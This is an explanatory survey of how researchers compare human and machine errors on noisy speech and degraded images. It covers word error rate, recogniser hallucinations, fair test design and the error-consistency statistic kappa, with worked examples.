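# Comparing Human and Machine Errors on Degraded Speech and Images

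## What it means to compare the mistakes of people and machines

Researchers compare the mistakes that people and computer systems make when a sound or an image is hard to recognise. They play the same noisy recordings to listeners and a speech recogniser, or show the same blurred photographs to viewers and an image classifier, then compare the answers item by item. The work draws on hearing science, the psychology of vision and machine learning.

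An observer, whether a person or a machine, has an error profile, which consists of the inputs it gets wrong and the wrong answers it gives. Two observers may each misname ten out of a hundred blurred photographs and still have different profiles, because they fail on different photographs or give different wrong answers, as when one calls a blurred cat a dog and the other calls it a cushion. Profiles can differ in more ways for speech, since the answer is a string of words and can go wrong at any point.

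### One sentence, three transcripts

In an invented example, someone in a hospital corridor says, "The nurse moved the morning dose to half past nine," as a trolley rattles past. A human listener and two automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, which turn recorded speech into text, each transcribe the recording. The transcripts are also invented.

| Transcript | Words substituted | Words deleted | Words inserted | Word error rate |
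|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener: "the nurse moved … half past" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Recogniser A: "the nerse moof the mornin dass to half past nime" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Recogniser B: "the nurse removed the warning notes at about half past five" | 5 | 0 | 1 | 60% |

The scores are close, but the transcripts would have very different effects on a ward. The listener's fragment has visible gaps, and a colleague who reads it will ask what moved and to when. Nobody will mistake the string of non-words for a finished message, though a reader who takes the time to sound it out could recover most of the original. The fluent transcript has no visible errors, but it describes an event that never happened, at a time nobody mentioned, and omits the change to the dose.

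Real observers make all three sorts of mistakes. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) tested native speakers of British English and two recognisers, Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper, on sentences in noise. According to the University of Zurich's article on the study, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the listeners nearly always wrote grammatical English but tended to leave fragments where they had missed something. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish. Whisper mostly produced complete grammatical sentences, but was more likely to fill the gaps with completely wrong information.

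### Counting word errors

The percentages in the table are word error rates (WER), the standard score for speech recognition. A program lines up the transcript with the words actually spoken, using the fewest possible edits, and counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). With N for the number of words spoken,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

For recogniser B, N is 10. "Removed" replaces "moved", "warning" replaces "morning", "notes" replaces "dose", "at" replaces "to" and "five" replaces "nine", so S is 5. Nothing is missing, so D is 0. "About" is an extra word, so I is 1. The word error rate is (5 + 0 + 1) / 10, or 60%.

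Extra words raise the numerator but not the denominator, so WER has no upper limit. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) write N as S + D + C, where C is the number of correct words, so WER exceeds 100% when insertions outnumber correct words. In their tests, Whisper sometimes repeated itself, and its worst transcript had a WER of roughly 2,160%. A few such outliers can distort an average. When de Oliveira and colleagues capped each recording's WER at 100%, the scores of one small Whisper model correlated with those of human listeners at 0.82 across recordings, compared with 0.32 without the cap.

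The score also depends on choices about spelling and layout that have little to do with hearing. When de Oliveira and colleagues left punctuation in the texts, recognisers that never write punctuation lost about ten percentage points. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-operated memory assistant, reports a more extreme case. Its reference texts for mixed Hindi and English speech were in Devanagari script, but the recogniser wrote in Latin letters, so much of the measured error came from the different scripts.

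### What the score leaves out

Even a carefully computed WER does not show how the errors are spread or how they affect the meaning. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eleven dictated sentences of about equal length, transcribed with a WER of 9%. The wrong words may be scattered evenly through the text, or ten sentences may be perfect and the eleventh lost. The paper also reports real pairs of this kind. On English dictated in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had WERs of 7.4% and 7.3%. When the same speaker whispered, their WERs were 34.7% and 8.8%, and nearly all of the difference came from words that Zoom's system left out. This gap did not show in the quiet-room scores, though its size is uncertain because the whispered set had only 16 messages (the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 52 points).

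People and machines can be similarly accurate yet make different kinds of errors. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, tested listeners and recognisers on Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. Whisper's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 20 sighted listeners with normal hearing. The listeners mostly dropped words (19% deletions, 12% substitutions and 6% insertions), while Whisper mostly substituted or inserted them (7% deletions, 18% substitutions and 19% insertions). These rates add up to far more than the average word error rates in the same paper (about 21% for the listeners and 24% for Whisper), so the direction of the contrast is more reliable than the exact numbers. The recogniser in *REMORA* also made few deletions on read English with added noise, with substitutions accounting for 9.85 of its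 10.58 points of error.

WER handles substitutions worst when they bear no resemblance to the original sound. Hallucinations, which are fluent output with no basis in the input, are errors of this kind. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) compares them with errors that stay close to the sound. In an example of a sound-based error, "millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch" became "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch", which a reader can still decode. In an example of a hallucination, a sentence about a Captain Lake who no longer looked like a London dandy became several lines of dialogue about someone called Annabel.

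Frieske and Shi then tested whether WER could identify a recogniser prone to such inventions. They trained one model on 360 hours of audiobooks, and four more on the same audiobooks plus recordings deliberately paired with unrelated text. On clean test speech, the first model had a WER of 7.27%. One of the four models trained with mismatched text did slightly better, at 6.99%, and only one was clearly worse, at 16.78%.

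WER can also miss hallucinations in recognisers that nobody has sabotaged. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), ten annotators listened to recordings of company earnings calls and marked hallucinations in the output of seven recognisers. They found some in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, and the WER scores of transcripts with and without hallucinations overlapped heavily. Many of the additions were harmless, such as a stray "okay" or "thank you". But even in the three recognisers that mainly added such words, a language model graded more than a quarter of the hallucinations as severely distorting the meaning. The researchers had picked recordings on which the recognisers disagreed, so the results don't show how often hallucinations occur in ordinary use.

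### Where the difficulty comes from

A degraded input is a sound or image that is harder to recognise than a clean one. Sorting degradations by origin is useful because people and machines are prepared in different ways for each kind.

Many degradations arise in the channel, between the source and the observer. Noise, competing voices and reverberation (the echo of a room) degrade speech, while blur or an obstructing object degrades a photograph. Experimenters can usually control the severity. For noise, they adjust the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which expresses in decibels how much louder the speech is than the noise. At 0 dB the two have equal power, at +10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth.

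Other difficulties come from the source. *Lexical Effects on the Perceived Clarity of Noise-Vocoded Speech* separates "environmental degradations" such as background noise from variation among talkers with different developmental, social and language histories. Unfamiliar accents and speech altered by illness or injury are difficulties of this second kind. Such speech can be hard to understand even in a clean recording, because the difficulty depends on how much the speaker differs from those the observer already knows. A listener who grew up with the accent may not find it hard at all.

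Experimenters also design distortions, such as playing short stretches of speech backwards, clipping the waveform, or cutting out a band of frequencies. These are useful because few people have ever practised on such sounds, so an observer's success or failure shows which parts of the signal it relies on. Lippmann and Carlson (1997), in *Speech recognition by humans and machines under conditions with severe channel variability*, noted that people readily understand speech with everything above 3 kHz, or everything below 1 kHz, removed. Recognisers trained on the full range of frequencies failed badly on both. In a digit task, a recogniser's accuracy was below 50% in many filtered and noisy conditions, but rose above 95% when it also estimated which frequency bands were still usable.

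These categories overlap. Filtering, for example, is also an ordinary effect of sending speech over a telephone line. Difficulty also depends on who is listening, so "human performance" on a degraded input means the performance of a particular group of people. At −10 dB, Aldholmi measured 85% accuracy for blind listeners, 60% for sighted listeners and 25% for people with hearing loss who had taken out their hearing aids.

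### From a tenfold gap to near parity

For most of the history of speech recognition, machines made so many more errors than people that the kind of error hardly mattered. The standard account of this gap is Lippmann (1997), *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, a review that gathered the lowest published error rates for people and machines on six collections of speech, from single digits to telephone conversations.

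| Material | Machine error | Human error |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of spoken digits (errors per string) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Queries to a naval database | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Newspaper sentences in car noise, 10 dB SNR | 12.8% | 1% |
| Business news, close microphone | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| Business news, cheap room microphone | 24% | 0.8% |
| Telephone conversations | 43% | 4% |

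Machine error was often more than ten times human error even on clear read speech, and noise, poor microphones and spontaneous talk raised machine error rates much faster than human ones. The individual figures are rough. Each machine result came from a different recogniser tuned to its own material, which makes the machines look better. Some human results also had an advantage, since the naval figure comes from one listener and the business-news figures from a majority vote of three. On the business news, individual listeners averaged 1.9% error, against 0.5% for the majority vote. Adjusting for these differences does not come close to closing the gap between human and machine error.

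Lippmann also looked for its cause. Listeners heard sentences filled with random words, such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", and got only 2% of the inserted words wrong. A leading recogniser with a vocabulary of similar size, but no knowledge of which words tend to follow which, got 17% wrong. With that knowledge, its error rate fell to 3.6%. The recogniser needed context to compensate for its poor identification of sounds, while people could do well on the sound alone. Lippmann added that many recognisers could turn passing environmental noises into well-formed sentences, an early description of what researchers now call hallucination.

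Twenty years later, human and machine errors looked much more alike, at least in telephone speech. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reported that a Microsoft recogniser made substantially the same errors as human transcribers. The one large exception was that the recogniser confused hesitations ("uh") with the small noises people make to show they are listening ("uh-huh"). In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), technically sophisticated judges tried to tell the human transcript from the machine's. They succeeded in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which guessing could easily produce.

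The gap in scores has since closed or reversed in some conditions. In the noise test of de Oliveira and colleagues, listeners got 85.6% of words right, while the best recognisers got 94 to 95%. However, in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) still found people ahead in reverberant rooms. When total scores are this close, a user can learn little from them about what will go wrong. Nor can a user assume that mach ​ines will make human-like mistakes, as they did in the telephone transcripts the judges saw, because the later recognisers that Patman and Chodroff tested in noise made mistakes quite unlike those of their listeners.

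### Two uses for the comparison

Scientists who study perception compare errors to find out whether a machine perceives as people do. If it does, it can serve as a model of hearing or sight, and experiments on it may help explain the brain. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because two observers can reach the same score in different ways. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) makes this case for vision using error consistency, which measures how much more often two observers get the same items right or wrong than their accuracies alone would predict. The image classifiers it covers agreed closely with one another, but their agreement with people was hardly above chance.

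For people who build or depend on these systems, the more practical question is whether anyone can foresee the failures and catch them. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), where participants tried to detect a recogniser's mistakes by ear, 62% felt they could tell from a sentence alone whether the recogniser was likely to get it wrong, and 24% felt they could not. These figures record participants' opinions of their own ability. People presumably learn which sentences are hard from experience with human listeners, so their judgment will mislead them where the machine has trouble with different sentences. Catching an error afterwards is no easier when the output is fluent, because, as Frieske and Shi point out, someone reading a lecture transcript may not be following the lecture itself.

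A machine whose errors resemble people's is not always more useful to them. A speech recogniser that outputs gibberish is not failing the way a person would, but anyone can see that it has failed. One that made the same errors as people would be easy to predict, but it would add little as a check on a human transcriber because both would get the same words wrong.

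## How to give people and machines the same test

A person and a machine can receive the same file and still take different tests. An image classifier reads the pixel values directly, while a person sees them displayed on a screen, through eyes that are sharp and sensitive to colour only near the centre of gaze. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that some alterations to a photograph are too small for an ordinary 8-bit display to reproduce. Because the screen never shows these alterations, missing them is not an error by the viewer.

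### A glance or a long listen

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people on distorted photographs. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it, and the viewer clicked on one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. Speech researchers have often tested people under much easier conditions. For *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper on a speech recogniser, online workers transcribed clips of about five seconds. They could replay each clip as often as they liked, and spent about 27 seconds on it. Two workers transcribed every clip, and only the better transcript counted.

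Showing people an image only briefly favours the machine. Geirhos and colleagues showed each image for a fifth of a second to limit the slower stage of human vision, in which signals loop back through the brain, because many classifiers have no equivalent. Under that limit, the best models matched or beat people on most of the distorted image sets. Letting people replay recordings as often as they like favours people, as does keeping the better of two attempts. No viewing time is neutral, since a classifier has no equivalent of looking longer, but researchers can test people at several durations and report each result.

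Two measurements of human error on the same telephone calls show how much the procedure matters. For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Microsoft used a commercial service in which one person transcribed and another corrected. Both heard the same short segments, each from one side of the call, that the recogniser was given. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) at IBM used three transcribers chosen for their past work, and a fourth checked each transcript. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* estimates that IBM's process involved roughly 12 to 18 listening passes in total, and adds that the transcribers had the whole conversation. IBM then reported the result from the transcriber with the fewest errors.

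| Word error rate | Calls between strangers | Calls between friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Both recognisers made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers and more than IBM's. Microsoft's procedure more closely matches what the recogniser received. IBM's is more relevant to a firm deciding whether to replace careful transcribers, who would normally hear the whole call.

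### Which answers count

Many classifiers can only choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can say whatever they like. This makes some machine errors look stranger than they are. Firestone describes patterns of bars and swirls that a classifier confidently labelled "crossword puzzle". People would be unlikely to volunteer that description, but those who had to choose from the classifier's labels agreed with it more often than chance.

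Free response can also hide what people have heard. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, used speech commands that a program had garbled so that a recogniser could still decode them but listeners could not transcribe them. Earlier researchers had concluded that people heard only noise. But listeners could tell the garbled speech from the same clip played backwards when given both. They could also complete familiar phrases and solve simple sums posed in garbled speech. Free transcription therefore favoured the machine, because it missed what people had partly heard and a choice between alternatives could detect.

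A short list of options makes the test easier for machines too, especially if the wrong options are implausible. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI chat model that accepts pictures, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories (*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, 2026). GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose between the official label and three random ones, 90.7% when the wrong options were easily confused with the right one, and 74.7% when it chose from all 1,000 labels. Researchers should therefore give people and machines the same options, and make the wrong ones plausible.

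Researchers must also decide whether "I could not make it out" is an acceptable answer. Geirhos and colleagues told their viewers to guess. In a transcription test, a blank counts as one deletion and a wrong word as one substitution, so leaving a gap scores no better than a wrong guess and worse than a right one. This favours recognisers that always produce a full sentence over cautious listeners. But if everyone must guess, researchers cannot tell whether people know when they have missed something. They can get both kinds of information by asking for a guess and then a confidence rating.

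Chat models sometimes give an answer that is not on the list of options. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, models did this on 0.9% to 26.8% of photographs, depending on the model. Some earlier researchers had marked all such answers wrong, which penalises a model for using a synonym. When Kisel and colleagues instead matched each of these answers to the label closest in meaning, the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, rose from 43.4% to 52.7%. Answers outside the list were most common for photographs whose list had no correct label.

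### Who takes the test, and on what equipment

Geirhos and colleagues gave each viewer 320 practice trials with a beep for every mistake, and paid €10 an hour with a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy. The practice images were undistorted, so viewers learned the task without getting used to the distortions. Chat models often get no such practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people may receive instructions, practice and attention checks while the model gets no preparation, which favours people. Researchers can correct for this by giving the model the same instructions and some worked examples. Pay matters too, and *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving visual puzzles, cautions that its average score describes how a paid online worker typically performs for a given rate of pay.

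In speech tests, listeners' language background can affect their scores as much as their effort does. In *Crowdsourcing for word recognition in noise*, Cooke, Barker and colleagues played English words recorded by British speakers to volunteers over the web. Volunteers with another first language did much worse than native speakers of British English, and, more surprisingly, so did native speakers of other varieties of English. A recogniser looks better when it is compared with listeners who don't know the accent or who have undetected hearing loss. Researchers can recruit people who know the accent and test their hearing, or report each group separately.

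Poor equipment also favours the machine, because the machine receives the file intact. Web volunteers with headphones outscored those using loudspeakers, and background noise at home lowered scores considerably. In the laboratory, Geirhos and colleagues used a calibrated screen at a fixed distance and checked everyone's eyesight. They also cropped the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the classifiers accept, because earlier experimenters had often shown people pictures of 256 by 256 pixels.

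The way pictures are presented also affects chat models' accuracy. According to the supplement to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% to 27.2% when the researchers sent ten pictures per request instead of one. The number of pictures did not affect GPT-4o, but its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when all the pictures in a request belonged to one category, because it tended to repeat the same label. Putting the pictures in random order prevents this.

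### The answer key

Before scoring transcripts, researchers normalise the text to remove differences in spelling and layout. The choice of rules can favour either people or machines. The Microsoft team adjusted its human transcripts by trial and error, and *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* acknowledges that this was effectively cheating on the transcribers' behalf. The recogniser also benefited, because a program deleted every "uh" and "um" from its output, where they could only have added errors. Some spelling differences remained, and the scoring counted "bensi" for "bentsy" as a human error seven times. A fairer method is to settle the rules beforehand on other recordings and apply them to both sides.

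Mistakes in the answer key favour any system that has learned to reproduce them. Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel 31,250 ImageNet photographs, allowing several labels for each. The annotators replaced the official label with others on about 10% of the photographs, and found nothing from ImageNet's list of categories in another 4%. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and PaliGemma 2, the weakest chat model tested, gained 10.8 percentage points. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at 90%. Kisel and colleagues concluded that much of the reported weakness of chat models at classifying images came from noisy labels and flawed test procedures.

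The correction nearly halved GPT-4o's deficit to EVA-02, from 13.7 points to 7.7. The scoring also gave every model credit for any answer on photographs without a valid label, which could add up to 4.3 points to a score. On the photographs with valid labels, GPT-4o still trailed by about eight points. The new answer key is also imperfect. When annotators rechecked difficult photographs on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, they accepted its answer, alone or alongside their own, about half the time.

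### Performance and competence

Firestone interprets failures using the distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A native speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone argues that before concluding that a machine lacks an ability, researchers should try giving the machine human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each.

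Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, offer a checklist with a similar purpose:

- Isolate the property under study from other differences between the two systems.
- Align the experimental conditions.
- Distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary.
- Test whether the result holds in other conditions.
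- Resist the habit of treating human perception as the reference point.

Both papers discuss an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or coarsened photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, while machine accuracy on the same images fell by 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that machines lacked features and processes critical for recognition.

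But the crops marked the point where *people* failed. Funke and colleagues ran a similar search using a neural network's responses to choose the crops, and the network's confidence in the right answer fell by 0.99. It also fell sharply on a second set of photographs. Firestone's advice to adapt the task and the checklist's point about conditions both apply here. The checklist also shows why the inference about "critical" features is faulty, since people do poorly on machine-chosen crops and nobody concludes that human vision lacks something essential.

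The two large drops are not directly comparable, because one is measured as a share of people and the other as a single network's confidence. Giving people and machines separate crops also leaves no shared items on which to compare their mistakes. On the original crops, people and machines still fail on different pictures, whatever their underlying abilities.

Firestone also cited a difference between people and machines that seemed to remain under fair testing. Nine networks had performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Funke and colleagues then trained a deeper network on 28,000 examples, and it did well. It still did worse on these problems than on spatial ones when trained on only 1,000 examples, but people have a lifetime of practice before they take such a test.

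*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost exclusively to discount a language model's successes, and rarely to explain its failures. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. But someone relying on a transcript needs the recogniser to perform well, because its hidden competence doesn't help them if the transcript gives the wrong dose.

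### A few people for hours, or many for minutes

Vision scientists often test a few people very thoroughly. For most of their distortions, Geirhos and colleagues had four observers each judge more than 1,000 images. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend this approach, arguing that each person is a replication of the whole experiment and that averaging over many people can hide real differences between them. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* instead recommends testing a large pool of participants and giving people and machines identical trials. Smith and Little see the two designs as ends of a continuum.

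Online testing makes it affordable to recruit many listeners. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), in which online workers typed number plates they heard in impaired recordings, lists lower cost and faster completion among the benefits. However, researchers have less control over how people listen. Cooke and colleagues attracted 2,120 volunteers in 20 days, but each heard only about 74 words on average. Even the best group, selected for suitable background, good equipment and high scores on easy words, did 13 percentage points worse than listeners in the laboratory.

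If one person gives 1,000 answers, a researcher can check whether that person and a machine fail on the same images, provided both have seen the same ones. But a study with four such observers gets only four answers per image, too few to establish which wrong answer is most common. A large online sample can show that listeners tend to hear "veil" as "fail", but not which errors any one listener tends to make.

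The mistakes that listeners share may also depend on where they take the test. Cooke and colleagues looked for words that at least half of the listeners misheard in the same way. They found 129 in the laboratory and 85 in the best web group, but only 33 were in both sets. For about a third of the confusions found only online, most laboratory listeners had heard the word correctly, so poor sound at home may have caused some of them. Researchers could screen many items online and retest the interesting ones in a laboratory.

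### What each side has met before

No protocol can give a person and a machine the same prior experience, but researchers can at least check whether the machine's training data overlaps with the test. Saon and colleagues pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the calls between strangers also appeared in the training recordings, and suspected that this helped the recognisers. The Microsoft team found that its recogniser had an error rate of 5.9% on those 36 speakers and 7.5% on the other four. However, the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these speakers, showed almost the same difference (6.0% and 7.7%). The other four speakers were probably just harder to understand, though four is a very small sample.

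Keeping the answers private is another partial remedy. Kisel and colleagues had not published their new labels when they ran their tests, so no model could have learned them, but the photographs had been widely used for years. Even these checks are impossible for people, because nobody has a record of every voice and noisy room in a listener's past. When a person and a machine make different mistakes on the same recording, matching the test conditions cannot show whether the cause is how they process sound or what they have heard before.

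## How agreement between errors is measured

After a person and a machine take the same test, the researcher must decide what counts as agreement between their answers. *Beyond accuracy* starts with the simplest choice, which is to mark every answer right or wrong and compare the marks. This first comparison ignores which wrong answer an observer gave. The observers can see the images in different orders, but they must see the same images.

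### Shared errors beyond chance

Two observers match on an item when both are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers match most of the time even if their errors are unrelated, so the match rate alone is not enough to measure agreement between errors. If two observers are each right on 95% of images and their errors are independent, they will match on 90.5% of the images, as Athreya and Malladi (2026) calculate in *More Accurate, Less Human*.

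Error consistency, written κ (kappa), takes this chance agreement out. If the two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Chance agreement is the sum:

p_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The observed agreement, p_obs, is the share of images on which the two marks really do match. Then

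κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than expected by chance, 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same images, and a negative value means that the observers tend to fail on different images. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that psychologists and doctors use to check whether two raters agree.

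Suppose two observers each get 70 of 100 images right. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. The table shows three pairs of observers with these accuracies.

| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 49 | 9 | 42 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Slight overlap | 51 | 11 | 38 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Clear overlap | 57 | 17 | 26 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

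Each observer makes 30 errors, so every additional shared error also adds one image that both get right. Eight more shared errors (17 instead of 9) therefore add 16 matches. On a test of this length, a small κ is weak evidence that two observers' errors are related. Two observers with unrelated errors would share 11 or more about a quarter of the time, but 17 or more only about twice in 10,000 tests.

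When many people have judged each image, Athreya and Malladi show that κ equals 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − p_exp), where m is 1 for images the model gets right and 0 for the rest, p is the share of people who got each image right, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two rise and fall together. κ therefore measures whether the model has trouble with the images that people find hard. Researchers can also correlate model and human scores directly. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) asked each model every question about charts ten times, then correlated its share of right answers on each question with people's.

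A high κ does not prove that two observers work in the same way. *Beyond accuracy* gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, two sorting programs that go through different steps but always produce the same list. Observers who work differently can also fail on the same images because some images are so dark or cluttered that almost any observer would fail on them. A low κ is better evidence that two observers work differently, since observers who used the same method ought to fail on the same images, but only if their accuracies allow a high κ.

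### How unequal accuracy limits κ

If a person is right on 50 of 100 images and a model is right on 90, their observed agreement cannot exceed 0.60. Even if the person also missed all ten images that the model missed, the two would differ on the other 40 that the person missed. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.50, so the highest possible κ is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.2.

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) give (1 − d)² / (1 + d²) as the general upper limit on κ when two accuracies differ by d. For a difference of 40 points, the limit is 0.31, which a pair can reach only if its accuracies are equally far from 50%, at 30% and 70%.

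κ is uninformative when either observer makes no errors. If a model gets every image right and a person gets 70% right, they agree on 70% of images. Chance agreement is also 70%, so κ is 0. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ is 0 whenever exactly one observer is perfect, whatever the other's accuracy. If both are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A κ of 0 can therefore mean either that two observers make unrelated errors or that one of them made none.

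The limit affects how to interpret the best-known result in this field. *Beyond accuracy* tested people and classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and counted naming the shape as right. People agreed with one another at a κ of 0.331, while ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, agreed with people at only 0.068. But people averaged 77.5% accuracy on these pictures and ResNet-50 got 18%, so κ between them could not have exceeded about 0.12. On line drawings, where people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 got 14%, the limit was about 0.05. A κ near zero on such images is therefore weak evidence that the classifier's errors are unlike people's, though they may well be. A network that had learned to rely more on shape reached a κ of 0.195 with people on the mixed pictures, possibly because its errors were more like theirs, or possibly just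 because its accuracy was closer to theirs.

Qian and colleagues reanalysed the line drawings and concluded that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low agreement between people and networks. They also think the high agreement between networks is partly an artefact of how the networks' outputs were converted into categories. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the experimenters converted these into 16 categories by averaging the probabilities of the labels in each. *Beyond accuracy* defends the averaging as optimal, but Qian and colleagues found that it left the networks with strong preferences for some categories. Two networks that overuse the same category will fail on many of the same images. With a different conversion, the extreme agreement between networks disappeared.

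Qian and colleagues designed their own measure, decision variable correlation, to be unaffected by accuracy and by such preferences. They assume that an observer choosing between, say, a boat and a car has an internal signal that favors one option more or less strongly, and they correlate two observers' signals across images. Estimating the signal this way requires internal data, so they used recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks. A gap therefore remains after the effect of accuracy is removed, though the evidence comes from two animals that looked at pictures without having to name anything.

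### κ as a share of copied answers

Klein and colleagues also offer a more concrete way to read κ. In their hypothetical model, the second observer copies the first one's mark, right or wrong, on some of the images. On the rest, the second observer is right or wrong independently, with the same accuracy as the first. κ is the share of marks copied. In the example where κ is 0.38, copying on 38 images guarantees 38 matches. On the other 62, the observers match by chance 58% of the time, which adds about 36 matches and gives the observed total of 74. The model is a way to express κ as a number of images and doesn't assume that real observers copy.

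This reading holds exactly when the two observers are equally accurate. Otherwise, κ is the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies and on who copies from whom. For a model that is right on 70% of images and a person who is right on 90%, κ is 0.53 times the copied share if the model copies from the person, and 1.24 times the copied share if the person copies from the model.

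The factor is exactly 1 when the source observer is right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose stimuli that people get right on 50% of trials, so that κ can be read as the share copied from people whatever the model's accuracy. With 16 categories, 50% is still far above the 6% expected from blind guessing. Unequal accuracy still limits κ, however. A model with 90% accuracy can copy at most a fifth of its marks from a person who is right half the time, because copying more would push its error rate above 10%, so the highest possible κ is again 0.2.

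### How many trials κ needs

κ varies from one set of images to another, and researchers have often reported it without saying by how much. Klein and colleagues estimate this variation by bootstrapping. They take the list of images with both observers' marks, randomly draw the same number of images from it, allowing repeats, and recalculate κ. They do this thousands of times and use the middle 95% of the values as a confidence interval.

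The intervals are wide. In simulations where the true κ was 0.5, the interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 trials, roughly the gap earlier work had found between people and machines. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. For the invented pair with 100 images and a κ of 0.38, the interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The estimate is also too low when observers are nearly perfect and trials are few, because in some random draws one observer makes no errors, which gives a κ of 0.

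Klein and colleagues recommend planning experiments with at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, with 90% as the upper limit. An accuracy of 75% gives enough errors to count without discouraging participants, but results are easier to interpret at the 50% described above. One set of stimuli cannot meet both targets, so researchers have to decide which matters more.

They then reanalysed the 2021 tests by Geirhos and colleagues, which covered 52 networks and usually four to six people per distortion. People still agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours. Across 10,000 random draws, the rank correlation with the published order (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of networks stayed in the same order. On Brain-Score,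 a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, one network was clearly the most consistent with people, but almost any other network in the top ten could have been second. The intervals for Brain-Score are estimates, because it does not store the networks' answers to individual images.

These intervals account for chance in which images were chosen but not in which people were, which could matter a good deal with only four to six people. They also don't correct for unequal accuracy. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a network do, so κ would tend to be higher between people anyway. The gap between people and machines is therefore statistically reliable, but its size partly reflects how many errors each makes.

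### Which wrong answer

κ takes no account of which wrong answer an observer gives. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that does in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, and compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who miss the same question may just have found it hard, but if they keep choosing the same wrong options, they probably share a misunderstanding, or the question is misleading.

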